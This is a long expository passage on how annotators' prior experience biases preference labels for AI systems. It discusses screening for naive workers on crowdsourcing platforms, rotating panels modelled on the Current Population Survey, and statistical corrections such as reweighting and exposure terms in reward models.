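If workers are screened out for saying they have experience, they have a financial reason to deny it. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) warns that participants may give incorrect information to get into more studies, and *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) discusses the same problem on Mechanical Turk. The software study needed people who could program in Node.js, and only 55 of 680 respondents met its criteria. A client can check whether someone can program by setting a problem, but it is much harder to check that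 someone has not done a task before, because an experienced worker only has to keep quiet about it.

Workers have less reason to lie about their experience if the client asks after the task and has promised to pay everyone. The client can then compare the labels of experienced and inexperienced workers instead of removing anyone. Asking in advance, when no particular job depends on the answer, also helps. Prolific stores participants' answers to profile questions and lets clients filter on them, and participants cannot see which filters a client has used. Most of these answers are still self-reports. Only the questions on age and country of residence are compulsory, so a filter on any other question also misses people who skipped it.

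### Capping total experience

A cap on past work relies on the platform's own count, so it doesn't depend on workers' memory or honesty. A volunteer pool for psychology experiments at the University of York limits each person to 100 hours, on the grounds that people's responses no longer reflect those of the general population after many experiments. A student who comes in for half an hour at a time would need 200 visits to reach that limit, while a full-time annotator would reach it in two and a half weeks.

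Prolific has offered a similar filter for a decade. In *New prescreening filter naive vs experienced participants*, Damer (2016) announced that researchers could recruit, for example, only people with fewer than ten earlier studies, and cited Chandler's finding that prior exposure can shrink effects. Clients can still set a minimum and maximum number of previous submissions, according to Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?*

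The filter counts every submission alike. With a maximum of ten, it excludes someone who has answered eleven surveys about shopping but never compared two AI outputs. It admits someone who has spent nine long sessions comparing them. It also doesn't count work on other platforms. Robinson and colleagues point out that the least experienced workers are also the least active, so a study open to everyone with fewer than 5,000 completed tasks will fill up mostly with people near that limit. They advise reserving some places for workers with fewer than 100.

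A client can also limit how much each person does within a project. In AI Task Builder, Prolific's tool for labelling jobs, the client sets the number of tasks per participant. This stops exposure from building up within a batch, but does nothing about what people learned earlier. Limits also slow recruitment. Prolific's *What's New* reports that studies that allow repeat participation fill about 18% faster than similar studies that do not.

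Prolific spreads studies across participants to some extent, telling them in *How are studies distributed* that they may temporarily receive fewer invitations if they have completed many studies recently. Clients can't rely on this for narrowly targeted jobs, because Prolific also tells researchers that it may prioritize speed when few people are eligible.

### Excluding people from earlier studies

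A client who keeps a list of participants can exclude only the people who did a particular task. On Mechanical Turk, psychologists did this with qualifications. A qualification was a label with a number attached, which a client could give to a worker and then require for entry to a task.

The client created a qualification that gave the value 1 to anyone who requested it, and opened the study only to workers with a 1. When someone finished, the client changed that worker's value to 2. A setting prevented workers from requesting the same qualification again, so they could not get the 1 back. The client then required a 1 for every related study.

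Many workers, especially the busiest, ignored tasks that made them request a qualification first. This slowed recruitment but also reduced the share of places that the busiest workers took. A client could avoid the delay by giving the qualification in advance to workers known to be eligible.

Prolific now has a simpler version, in which a client selects earlier studies and the platform excludes everyone who took part in them, including people who gave up or ran out of time. According to Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?*, the filter covers only studies in the client's current workspace, and only people who completed the earlier study before the new one opened, so two studies that run at the same time can still share participants.

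Other recruitment services differ in whom they count as a past participant. Respondent's *Filtering by past participation* describes a filter that can cover everyone the client's organisation has ever paid, or only those who took part within a chosen number of months. A time limit makes sense if the effects of exposure fade, as the survey research on sensitive questions suggests, but nobody knows how long they last in labelling. Cint's *Exclude panelists in your projects* describes how clients can also exclude people who answered the screening questions but were not admitted. CloudResearch's *How Do I Set Inclusion and Exclusion Criteria on Prime Panels?* describes a filter for people who completed selected surveys.

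Without screening for returning workers, repeat participation can be very common. Ramírez and colleagues posted 16 versions of a text classification task on the platform Figure Eight and found that 38% of the 631 workers took part more than once, while 30% moved between versions that were supposed to have separate participants. Some versions highlighted useful passages and others highlighted useless ones. Workers who had seen the useless highlights took longer when they later saw useful ones, possibly because they no longer trusted them. Removing the influence of returning workers would have meant discarding 38% of the contributions.

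Browser fingerprinting can block repeat visits by recognising a browser from its combination of settings and features, but a worker can get around it by using another device. Screening by platform ID is harder to evade, but it misses workers who have a second account. According to Prolific's *AI Task Builder FAQs*, all participants go through "bank-grade identity checks" when they join, which should make second accounts uncommon there.

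### Sharing lists between teams

Two teams on the same platform can exclude each other's past participants by exchanging worker IDs. On Mechanical Turk, a client could assign a qualification to workers who had never worked for it, so laboratories could pool their lists. On Prolific, a client can now enter those IDs in a custom blocklist, which works across separate accounts.

University laboratories that study the same puzzle have good reason to share lists of past participants. AI companies have less reason to do so, because a list of annotators could reveal the size and timing of a confidential project. A vendor that supplies annotators to several AI companies could identify repeat workers itself without showing any company the others' records, although its contracts might forbid this.

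Shared lists of worker IDs also cannot identify people who move to another platform. CloudResearch's *MTurk Is Shutting Down. Migrate to Connect AI* (2026), which advertised the company's own replacement service, told researchers to download the IDs they used for exclusions before Mechanical Turk closed. It said that no platform could carry those identities over. The lists can still help researchers analyse old data.

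### Recruiting from a different pool

A client can avoid relying on records of workers' past participation by recruiting where people are unlikely to have seen the task. Chandler and colleagues found that far fewer members of market-research panels than Mechanical Turk workers had seen the trolley problem. A developer collecting preference labels could recruit from such panels or invite users of its own product.

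Recruiting from survey panels is probably the strongest screen, because it also excludes people whose labelling experience isn't recorded on any list. But someone can belong to both a survey panel and a labelling platform, and panels can lose their advantage once AI companies start recruiting from them, as they already do on Prolific.

Specialists are the hardest to replace. According to *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026), Prolific had more than 330,000 participants active within 90 days, but only a little over 700 verified doctors. Prolific advises clients to expect a response from 40–50% of eligible people, so a medical project might get about 300 doctors before it had to invite the same ones again.

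### Two experiments with inexperienced workers

Robinson and colleagues tested whether newcomers to Mechanical Turk gave usable answers. In the first experiment, they ran the same 15-minute study with three entry rules. Workers in the standard sample needed an approval rate of at least 95% and more than 100 completed tasks, those in the inexperienced sample needed fewer than 50 completed tasks, and the open sample had no requirements. The three samples totaled 758 people. A second experiment, almost a year later, compared standard and inexperienced samples totaling 302 people.

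Dropping the requirements hardly changed who took part. In the open sample, 85% of workers had completed more than 1,000 tasks, and only seven had completed fewer than 100. Newcomers entered in large numbers only when the researchers excluded experienced workers.

| Result | Standard, first | Inexperienced, first | Standard, second | Inexperienced, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen the Cognitive Reflection Test | 75.0% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 20.5% |
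| Had seen the trolley problem | 63.8% | 14.0% | 75.5% | 9.9% |
| Had seen the disease problem | 32.3% | 2.3% | 45.0% | 2.0% |
| Passed all four attention checks | 81.2% | 78.6% | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Gave inconsistent personality answers | 11.7% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Effect in the Mount Everest question (d) | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Effect in the disease problem (points) | 29.1 | 31.4 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
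| Effect in the trolley problem (points) | 48.4 | 73.5 | 48.3 | 61.4 |
| Average time (minutes) | 12.7 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The screen greatly reduced familiarity but did not remove it. More than a quarter of the first inexperienced sample said they had seen the Cognitive Reflection Test, perhaps at university or on another platform, so a low task count does not guarantee that a worker is new to a task.

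The evidence on the quality of newcomers' answers is mixed. Fewer newcomers contradicted themselves on pairs of opposite statements, such as being organised and being disorganised. But in the second experiment, 21% of them failed at least one attention check, compared with 9% of the standard sample, a difference that Robinson and colleagues call slight. Part of this difference may be because experienced workers have learned to spot such checks. Newcomers' answers to different questions about the same personality trait were also less consistent, at about the level of an ordinary internet sample.

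All three psychological effects appeared among newcomers. The trolley effect was clearly larger for them in the first experiment, but the difference in the second could have been due to chance. The other two effects were about the same size in both groups.

Another result from the disease problem matters more for preference labels. In the first experiment, when the question described lives saved, 77% of the standard sample chose the safe option, compared with 61% of newcomers. When it described lives lost, the figures were 48% and 30%. The second experiment had the same pattern, with gaps of 12 and 16 points. Experienced workers were more cautious with both wordings, so the average answer differed greatly between the groups while the effect of the wording was nearly the same. It is unclear whether experience made workers more cautious or cautious people stayed longer.

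The researchers worked for the company that sold TurkPrime's recruitment tools and later became CloudResearch, so they had a commercial interest in showing that the platform still had plenty of good participants. They published their data, and their main results are plausible, but the study used a short survey and was done before chatbots could fill one in. They acknowledge that they had no evidence about how newcomers perform on tasks that last an hour or more, as labelling often does.

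### What newcomers cost

Newcomers cost more per label because they are slower, need training and may leave after a few comparisons. A simple estimate is

cost per usable label = w × (t + T/m) / (1 − f)

Here w is pay per minute, t is the time per comparison, T is the training time, m is the number of labels each person gives, and f is the share of labels the client has to discard.

The figures in this example are invented, except that newcomers are 40% slower, as in Robinson's first experiment. Suppose the client pays $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute, and training takes 20 minutes. Experienced annotators take two minutes per comparison and give 250 labels each. The client discards none of these labels, which cost 52 cents each. Newcomers take 2.8 minutes per comparison and give ten labels each, and the client discards 10% of their work. Each usable label from a newcomer therefore costs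 $1.33, so 10,000 of them cost about $13,300 instead of $5,200.

The experienced annotators' cheaper labels may still be worse value. After adjusting, as before, for the similarity between one person's labels, each independent label would cost about $7 from 40 experienced annotators and less than $2 from 1,000 newcomers. The newcomers' advantage comes from hiring more people, so a client would also get this advantage from 1,000 experienced annotators who gave ten labels each.

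Training also makes workers less naive, because twenty minutes of practice comparisons with an answer key count as prior exposure. Even an untrained newcomer has some experience by the fiftieth pair. A developer who wants first impressions can therefore use only the first few labels from each person. If the job requires skill, such as finding errors in code, those labels may also be the least accurate.

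Recruitment was fast enough for a small study. Both of Robinson's inexperienced samples filled about as quickly as the standard ones. The team also invited 100 random people from a pool of 17,198 workers who had completed between one and 100 tasks in the previous month, and 48 completed the study. A large labelling project would need far more workers. About 4,700 new American workers a month took tasks through TurkPrime between 2016 and early 2019. If half of them accepted an invitation, a single client could recruit about 2,350 a month, assuming no other client was competing for them.

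Fraud is harder to detect among newcomers, because an account with two submissions has almost no record to check. A cap can also concentrate fraud. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are new enough to pass the cap, and 1,000 of those are second accounts opened by experienced workers. These second accounts make up 1% of the platform but 20% of the accounts that pass the screen. The cap gives workers a reason to open second accounts, since those who have reached the limit can return only by appearing to be new.

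Quotas for inexperienced workers would reduce experienced workers' income. Robinson and colleagues suggest that researchers could reserve 70% of places for workers who have completed fewer than 1,000 tasks. The other 30% would be left for more experienced workers, who had been taking almost 88% of the tasks. If every client used this quota and the amount of work stayed the same, experienced workers would lose about two-thirds of their work. The team did not propose the quota for every study, and recommended experienced workers for long or complicated tasks. But workers on Prolific cannot see the filters, so someone who has worked carefully for years may notice only that fewer jobs appear.

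### Replacing one bias with another

Screening for naive workers changes a sample's demographics as well as its level of experience. In Robinson's first experiment, 54% of the inexperienced sample were Christian and 31% were Democrats, compared with 38% and 48% of the standard sample. The inexperienced workers were also more likely to be married and to have children.

Whether that helps depends on the intended users. Let T be their average answer, and let E, E₀ and N stand, as before, for the averages of experienced workers, the same workers without exposure, and newcomers. Then

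error with experienced workers = (E − E₀) + (E₀ − T)

error with newcomers = N − T

Suppose 60% of intended users would choose the more polished of two answers. Experienced workers choose it 45% of the time, but would have chosen it 58% of the time without exposure. Their error is −15 points, of which −13 come from exposure and −2 from selection. If the newcomers especially like polish and choose the more polished answer 74% of the time, their error is +14 points. Screening for newcomers would then remove the exposure effect but add a selection effect of almost the same size.

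Newcomers can be an unusual group because of how they heard about the platform. Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* describes a sudden rise in sign-ups, after which the company said it would watch the pool more closely until it had better tools for balancing samples by demographic group. During such a surge, a filter for people with few submissions would select mainly those who had seen the same videos. In Robinson's experiments, by contrast, newcomers were probably closer to the American public than experienced workers were, at least in religion. A client has to check each time how representative the newcomers are, and can balance the sample only on characteristics it has measured.

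### Changing the task instead of the workers

A client can also keep experienced annotators but give them new prompts, so that they can rely less on their experience. New prompts stop them from repeating choices they remember, but not from applying habits such as choosing the longer answer.

The audit pairs suggested earlier, in which a habit leads to the wrong choice, could also discourage the habit if the client included enough of them. But the client has to know about the habit to write such pairs, and a set balanced this way no longer resembles the model's normal outputs.

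A client can also hide the purpose of the task. For example, a client interested in code comments could avoid mentioning them, vary several other features of the programs, and ask which program the annotator would rather maintain. This makes it harder for annotators to guess what the client wants, but they may each use a different criterion. A client that needs a specific judgement, such as which answer is safer, still has to ask for it.

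The comparison format is hard to disguise. Osbourne describes a new two-column layout in Prolific's labelling tool that suits side-by-side comparisons, and anyone who has used it for one client will probably recognise it when working for another. Even someone new to comparisons will understand the format after a few pairs. If a disguise lasted for five pairs per person, collecting 10,000 labels would require 2,000 people.

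## Rotating panels and statistical correction

A developer can control how experienced the whole group of annotators is at any time, instead of screening out experienced individuals. Survey organisations do this with a rotating panel, in which groups of people join on staggered dates and leave after a fixed number of rounds. Newcomers keep replacing experienced members, and the organisers can compare the answers of people who have taken part for different lengths of time.

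### The Current Population Survey

The best-known rotating panel is the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate. Each month the Census Bureau tries to interview about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A household is in the survey for four months, out for eight, and then back in for the same four calendar months a year later.

A new group of households starts every month, so each month's sample contains eight groups, from one having its first interview to one having its eighth. Each group is meant to represent the whole country, so all eight should have the same unemployment rate, apart from chance differences. *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that in the first half of 2014 the rate was 7.5% in the first group and 6.1% in the last, while the official rate was 6.5%. The gap has grown from an average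 of half a percentage point between 1976 and 1980 to a full point between 2009 and 2013. The groups differ mainly in how many jobless people say they are looking for work, and those who aren't looking are counted as outside the labour force rather than unemployed.

Rotation keeps the panel's average experience steady. With eight equal groups, the average household has been scheduled for 3.5 earlier interviews in every month. If experience always lowers the measured rate by the same amount, the error cancels out when BLS calculates the change from one month to the next. Bailar made this argument in 1975, but Solon showed in 1986 that it fails if the error is proportional to the rate. For example, if the survey always counted 90% of unemployment, a rise from 5% to 10% would appear as a rise from 4.5% to 9%.

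### Why the groups disagree

One reason is that some households refuse to answer or can't be reached, so the households that give a first interview are not quite the same as those that give an eighth. When BLS redesigned the survey in 1994, nonresponse jumped by about two percentage points and the gap between the groups widened. When Krueger and colleagues adjusted for nonresponse, the estimated increase in the gap fell by almost half. Demographic groups with more nonresponse also had larger gaps. The gap grew much less among people who answered all eight interviews than among people who missed some. In the journal version, Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017) describe it as stable for households that always responded. The evidence is observational, as they acknowledge, but all of it suggests that nonresponse contributes to the gap.

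Researchers disagree about whether repeated questioning also matters. Krueger and colleagues think it is not the main cause. They found no such bias in Canada's labour force survey, which also interviews people repeatedly. In the American survey, the gap was large even among people unemployed for less than a month, who had had little chance to tire of questions about their job search.

Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, argue that this last comparison is misleading. Since 1994, when people remain unemployed from one interview to the next, interviewers have added the weeks between interviews to their previous answer about how long they had been looking for work, instead of asking again. As a result, nobody counted as unemployed at the first interview can appear at the second as unemployed for less than five weeks,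 so that category shrinks automatically.

Ahn and Hamilton compared the same people's answers across interviews. Among those who answered both the first and second interviews, unemployment fell from 6.50% to 6.23%. Among those who answered both the second and third, it fell from 6.22% to 5.99%. Dropout can't explain these declines. A real fall in unemployment from one month to the next can't plausibly explain them either, because the figures are averages over almost twenty years. Nonresponse and repeated questioning probably both contribute, and the Canadian result suggests that the effect of repeated questioning depends on the survey's design.

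### Translating the answers

Ahn and Hamilton also developed a way to correct the figures. They first add "missing" to the three usual categories of employed, unemployed and outside the labour force, so that people who skip an interview stay in the records. They then compare each group's answers with those of the group having its first interview in the same month, and use the average differences over several years to translate one into the other:

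R_j × π_j = π₁

Here π_j lists the shares of people in the four categories at interview j, π₁ does the same for the first interview, and R_j is a table of conversion rates. For example, one rate is the proportion of people who say at the eighth interview that they are outside the labour force but would have counted as unemployed at their first. The method uses the answers of all eight groups, translated into first-interview terms, and raises the estimated unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage points on average.

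Another adjustment accounts for people missing from the survey. The team infers their likely employment status from what they report when they return, and finds they are more likely than others to be unemployed. The adjustment adds a further 0.3 points.

The same method could adjust all the data to match the eighth interview instead, so a researcher must choose which interview to treat as the standard. Ahn and Hamilton choose the first because they think some people later become less engaged or feel ashamed of still being out of work. They point out that people over 50 who say they are retired get a shorter interview, and that those who call themselves retired or disabled in later interviews are more likely to be back in the labour force a month later. Krueger and colleagues checked which groups best tracked other measures of the economy. The earlier groups did somewhat better on some measures,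 but giving them more weight did not significantly improve predictions of inflation or growth.

Developers would face the same choice with preference labels. A rotating panel can show that new and experienced annotators prefer different outputs, but developers would need other evidence, or would have to decide whom the product is for, to choose which group's preferences to use.

### A rotating panel of annotators

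Suppose a developer wants 180 annotators at work at any time. It could divide them into three groups of 60 and replace the longest-serving group each month, so that each annotator stays for three months.

The developer first recruits a batch of people and randomly assigns them to start this month, next month or the month after. If people chose their own start dates, the January group might be keener than the March group. The wait should be short, because people may lose interest or take labelling work elsewhere.

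All annotators leave the panel after three months, including the best ones. If the developer kept the best, the most experienced group would also be a selected group, and the developer could no longer separate the effect of experience from the effect of selection.

Each annotator gives 100 labels a month. Without this cap, two people with the same start date could have very different amounts of experience. If some annotators give fewer than 100, the developer should still compare whole groups by start date, because those who label more may have different tastes.

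The developer also distributes the pairs of outputs at random. Otherwise, experienced annotators might get harder pairs, and their labels would differ even if experience had no effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar point about its own hypothesis: a link between exposure and preferences shows causation only if the study design separates exposure from changes in the mix of tasks.

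Finally, the groups need anchor items, a shared set of 20 pairs that all three groups judge in the same week each month, mixed in with their other work. These pairs need no answer key, which helps because preference data often have no correct labels to check against, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes. Because the developer compares groups within the same week, it can write new anchor pairs every month so that annotators cannot repeat answers from memory. To check whether later newcomers differ from earlier ones, it can keep a separate set of pairs and give it to each group only in that group's first week.

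Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, describe a similar practice in large essay exams, where organisers slip in calibration essays and give feedback to graders who deviate. A developer who wants to collect annotators' own preferences should leave out the feedback.

At the start of each month, people in the three groups have given 0, 100 and 200 labels each, so the average is 100. If the developer had kept one team working at the same pace, each person would have given 1,100 labels by the start of the twelfth month.

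### Estimating the exposure effect

The table shows invented results for this panel. Each figure is the share of choices that went to the more polished output in the anchor pairs.

| Group | March anchor pairs | April anchor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 54% | has left |
| Started in February | 57% | 50% |
| Started in March | 60% | 53% |
| Started in April | not yet started | 56% |

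Within each column, every extra month on the panel lowers the share by 3 percentage points, so the estimated exposure effect is −3 points per 100 labels. This corresponds to a change of about −0.12 in the reward model's reward gap.

The March group chose the polished output 60% of the time in March and 53% in April. April's newcomers chose it 56% of the time, so 4 of the 7 points come from something that affected newcomers too. The polished outputs in the April pairs may have been less appealing. A developer with only the March group might have attributed all 7 points to experience.

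In March, the three groups together chose the polished output 57% of the time, 3 points less often than the newcomers. Rotation would keep the average 3 points below the newcomers' rate if the exposure effect stayed the same. A fixed team's rate would fall another 3 points each month for as long as the effect continued.

One month of anchor pairs gives only a rough estimate of the 6-point gap between the newest and oldest groups. Each group makes 1,200 judgements, but one person's judgements tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5.5 points. Twelve monthly comparisons would reduce it to less than 2 points. The anchor pairs take up a fifth of the annotators' work, though the developer can also use those labels for training.

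Monthly checks also create a problem, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time will eventually raise one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied this with AI judges, which can change when a company updates the underlying model. When a product's average score falls, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. To tell which, Li had the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items, so any lasting change in their scores must have come from the judge. The method correctly attributed a change of model version to the judge in 60 out of 60 runs. A common method that retested the same scores after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Human judges, unlike AI judges, can remember the items, but a developer who continuously monitors anchor results also needs a test designed for repeated checks.

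### Separating experience from the calendar

The estimate of −3 points depends on the random start dates. The difficulty is that

time in panel = calendar date − entry date

Once two of these are known, the third is fixed, so data cannot separate steady effects of all three. Suppose each month of calendar time changes the answers by a, each month's delay in entry by b, and each month in the panel by x. Then, for any number k,

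a·c + b·g + x·t = (a + k)·c + (b − k)·g + (x − k)·t

where c is the calendar date, g is the entry date and t = c − g is the time in panel. The extra terms add up to zero, so many different combinations of effects fit the same data.

The figures in the table fit a = −4, b = 0 and x = −3, but they fit equally well with a = −7, b = +3 and x = 0. In the second case, everyone's liking for polish falls by 7 points a month, each new group likes polish 3 points more than the group before it, and experience has no effect. More anchor pairs or more annotators would not show which account is right.

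Random entry solves the problem by justifying setting b to zero. If workers are randomly assigned to start in March or April, the two groups should have the same tastes on average. The ambiguity applies only to steady trends, so even without random entry, the data could show that an effect levels off after the first month.

In the example, time in panel also rises with the number of labels completed, so the developer can't tell whether annotators changed because of the work or because three months had passed. The Current Population Survey accidentally separated time in panel from participation in 2025, when a government shutdown cancelled the October interviews but the rotation continued. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the households that should have started in October were counted as being in their second month in November,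 although they were having their first interview. A developer could separate the two deliberately by giving some randomly chosen annotators a month off.

The shutdown also shows how entry groups can differ. The Census Bureau usually writes to households before their first interview, but it sent no letters before the November survey. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, found that households that entered after the shutdown responded at below-trend rates in 12 of 13 comparisons. A researcher comparing their answers with those of earlier groups could mistake this difference for an effect of experience.

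### When annotators drop out

Random entry makes the groups alike at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. Suppose experience has no effect, and the January group begins with 30 people who choose the polished output 75% of the time and 30 who choose it 45% of the time, for an average of 60%. By March, 18 people have left from the first 30 and 2 from the second. The remaining 40 choose the polished output 54% of the time, as in the table, even though no one's preferences have changed.

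The Current Population Survey has a similar problem. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott show that households that leave the survey or join it late differ from those that answer consistently, and that this has left people in the labour force underrepresented, especially since 2010. This bias can grow as fewer households respond, and the response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to a record low of 64.0% in November 2025.

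The developer can reduce this bias by comparing people who stay equally long. In the example, it would wait until May to see which members of the March group were still there, then use only those people's answers from March. If people drop out of both groups in the same way, the March members who stayed will also have chosen the polished output 54% of the time, and the apparent exposure effect disappears. Halpern-Manners used the same idea when he compared returning survey participants only with newcomers who later came back. However, the result arrives two months late and applies only to people who stay. If the annotators whom experience changes most are also the ones who quit, the estimate will be too small.

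Developers should also track dropout separately for each group. By February 2026, the Current Population Survey's overall response rate seemed to have recovered from the shutdown, but Miller and Pitts found that households that had been in the survey longer were responding more than expected, which hid the low response among new ones.

### Would annotators stay?

A rotating panel requires people to come back for several months. *Daily Turking* (2021) offers some evidence that crowd workers will. It reports that 37% of Mechanical Turk workers who were asked to complete a task every day for 31 days completed all 31, and 68% completed at least three-quarters. At those rates, about 22 of 60 annotators would complete every task and about 41 would complete at least three-quarters. This is enough to run a panel, but the dropout example above shows how much bias losing a third of a group could cause.

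Raising pay with each task significantly increased the share of people who finished, and submissions jumped after reminders. In a rotating panel, however, rising pay would mean that experienced annotators always earned more than new ones, so the developer could mistake an effect of pay for an effect of experience. A flat rate with a bonus for finishing would mostly avoid this. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), which includes a survey of crowd workers about long-running studies, recommends partial payments and bonuses.

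Recruitment is the other constraint. The example panel needs 60 new people a month, or 720 a year. That is feasible for general tasks, but Prolific has fewer than 720 verified doctors. Specialists would have to return after a break, as households do in the Current Population Survey, and a break may not undo the effects of experience. In that survey, measured unemployment rises slightly when households return after eight months off but stays well below the rate at their first interview.

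No published labelling project appears to have used a full rotating panel, with staggered random entry, a fixed term and common anchor items, but some have capped how much each worker can label. *TWEET-FID* (2022), a dataset of tweets about food poisoning, limited workers to 10 tasks in each of eight batches, partly to reduce bias. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) limited annotators to 30 tasks per project, or 300 recordings. Its actors had improvised only 15 situations, and the team worried that annotators would recognise a situation from a few words and let that influence how they judged the emotion. Caps like these limit exposure, but they don't create groups with known differences in experience that could be compared.

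*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) comes closer to using anchor items. It recommends that annotators relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch to catch drift early. It also recommends that everyone finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies when labels change over time.

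Other projects keep their best annotators instead of rotating them. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), researchers kept a list of annotators who did well and, once it was long enough, sent all the remaining batches to the people on it. One person completed 24 batches of 90 items. Reusing good annotators is a sensible way to get careful work, and a developer who rotated them would lose some of that reliability.

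### Correcting labels after collection

With or without a rotating panel, a developer can also correct for experience when analysing the labels. All the methods below need a record of who gave each label. Most also need the order of the labels, and ideally there would be a record of each annotator's earlier work on similar tasks.

One method is to add the exposure term to the reward model, as in the earlier formula, and then choose the level of exposure at which to score outputs. With the invented figures from March, the reward gap in favour of the polished output is 0.41 at zero exposure and 0.16 at 200 labels. A developer building a product for first-time users would train with the scores for zero exposure. To use the formula, the developer has to list the features that experience affects, such as polish or length. A neural network could take the exposure figure as an extra input and learn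 which features matter, but it would need many more labels. Both versions need labels from people at or near the chosen level, so if every annotator has given at least 1,000 labels, a score for newcomers is a guess.

If annotators' choices change because they have become more skilled, this correction removes the improvement. Experienced annotators may choose polished answers less often because they have learned to spot errors in confident prose, in which case setting exposure to zero would bring back the newcomers' mistakes. Soprano reports that crowd workers became better over time at judging whether statements were true, which is some evidence that experience helps with this kind of task. A developer could ask annotators separately which answer is more accurate and which is more pleasant to read, then correct only the style judgements for experience. To check that experienced annotators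 are more accurate, the developer would need some pairs for which it knows the right answer.

A simpler method is reweighting, where the developer gives less weight to each label from people who label a lot, so that they no longer dominate the average. In the earlier example, where 11% of the annotators gave 65% of the labels, counting every annotator equally would raise the polished answer's share from 50.3% to 58.4%. That is still below the newcomers' 60% because the experienced 11% still count. Reweighting also makes the result less precise. In this example, 10,000 weighted labels would be about as precise as 4,400 equally weighted ones, even before allowing for the similarity between one person's answers.

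Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested a version of this on tasks with correct answers. They estimated how likely each worker was to answer each item, and weighted each label by one divided by that probability. In a dataset where the busiest workers tended to be less accurate, the method raised the accuracy of majority voting from 76.9% to 80.9% when there were two labels per item. In another, where activity and accuracy were almost unrelated, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. In simulations where the busiest workers were the most accurate, ordinary voting did better, because reweighting reduced the influence of the people most likely to be right. Ueda and colleagues point out that a developer usually can't tell which situation applies without knowing the correct answers.

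A developer can also estimate each annotator's personal leaning:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + u_i·d)

Here u_i is how much more annotator i likes a feature than the average annotator does, and d is the amount of that feature in output A minus the amount in output B. Fitting this model requires many labels per person, and annotators have to judge overlapping or randomly assigned pairs. Six labels each, as in one of the datasets described earlier, would be far too few.

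Estimating each worker's personal leaning prevents a few heavy contributors with unusual tastes from distorting the scores. It does not remove a shift that everyone shares, because each leaning is measured from the average, which has also moved. It also assumes that each person stays the same over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes an annotator who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly and then became much less accurate. A single number for that person would be wrong for both parts of the session.

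Including both personal leanings and the exposure term in the model partly addresses both problems. The model then estimates the exposure effect from changes in each person's labels, so lasting differences between those who stay and those who leave no longer distort it. But if everyone started on the same day, those changes could still come from something else that happened during the same period, such as the company releasing a new model. The developer would need annotators with different start dates to separate such events from the effect of exposure.
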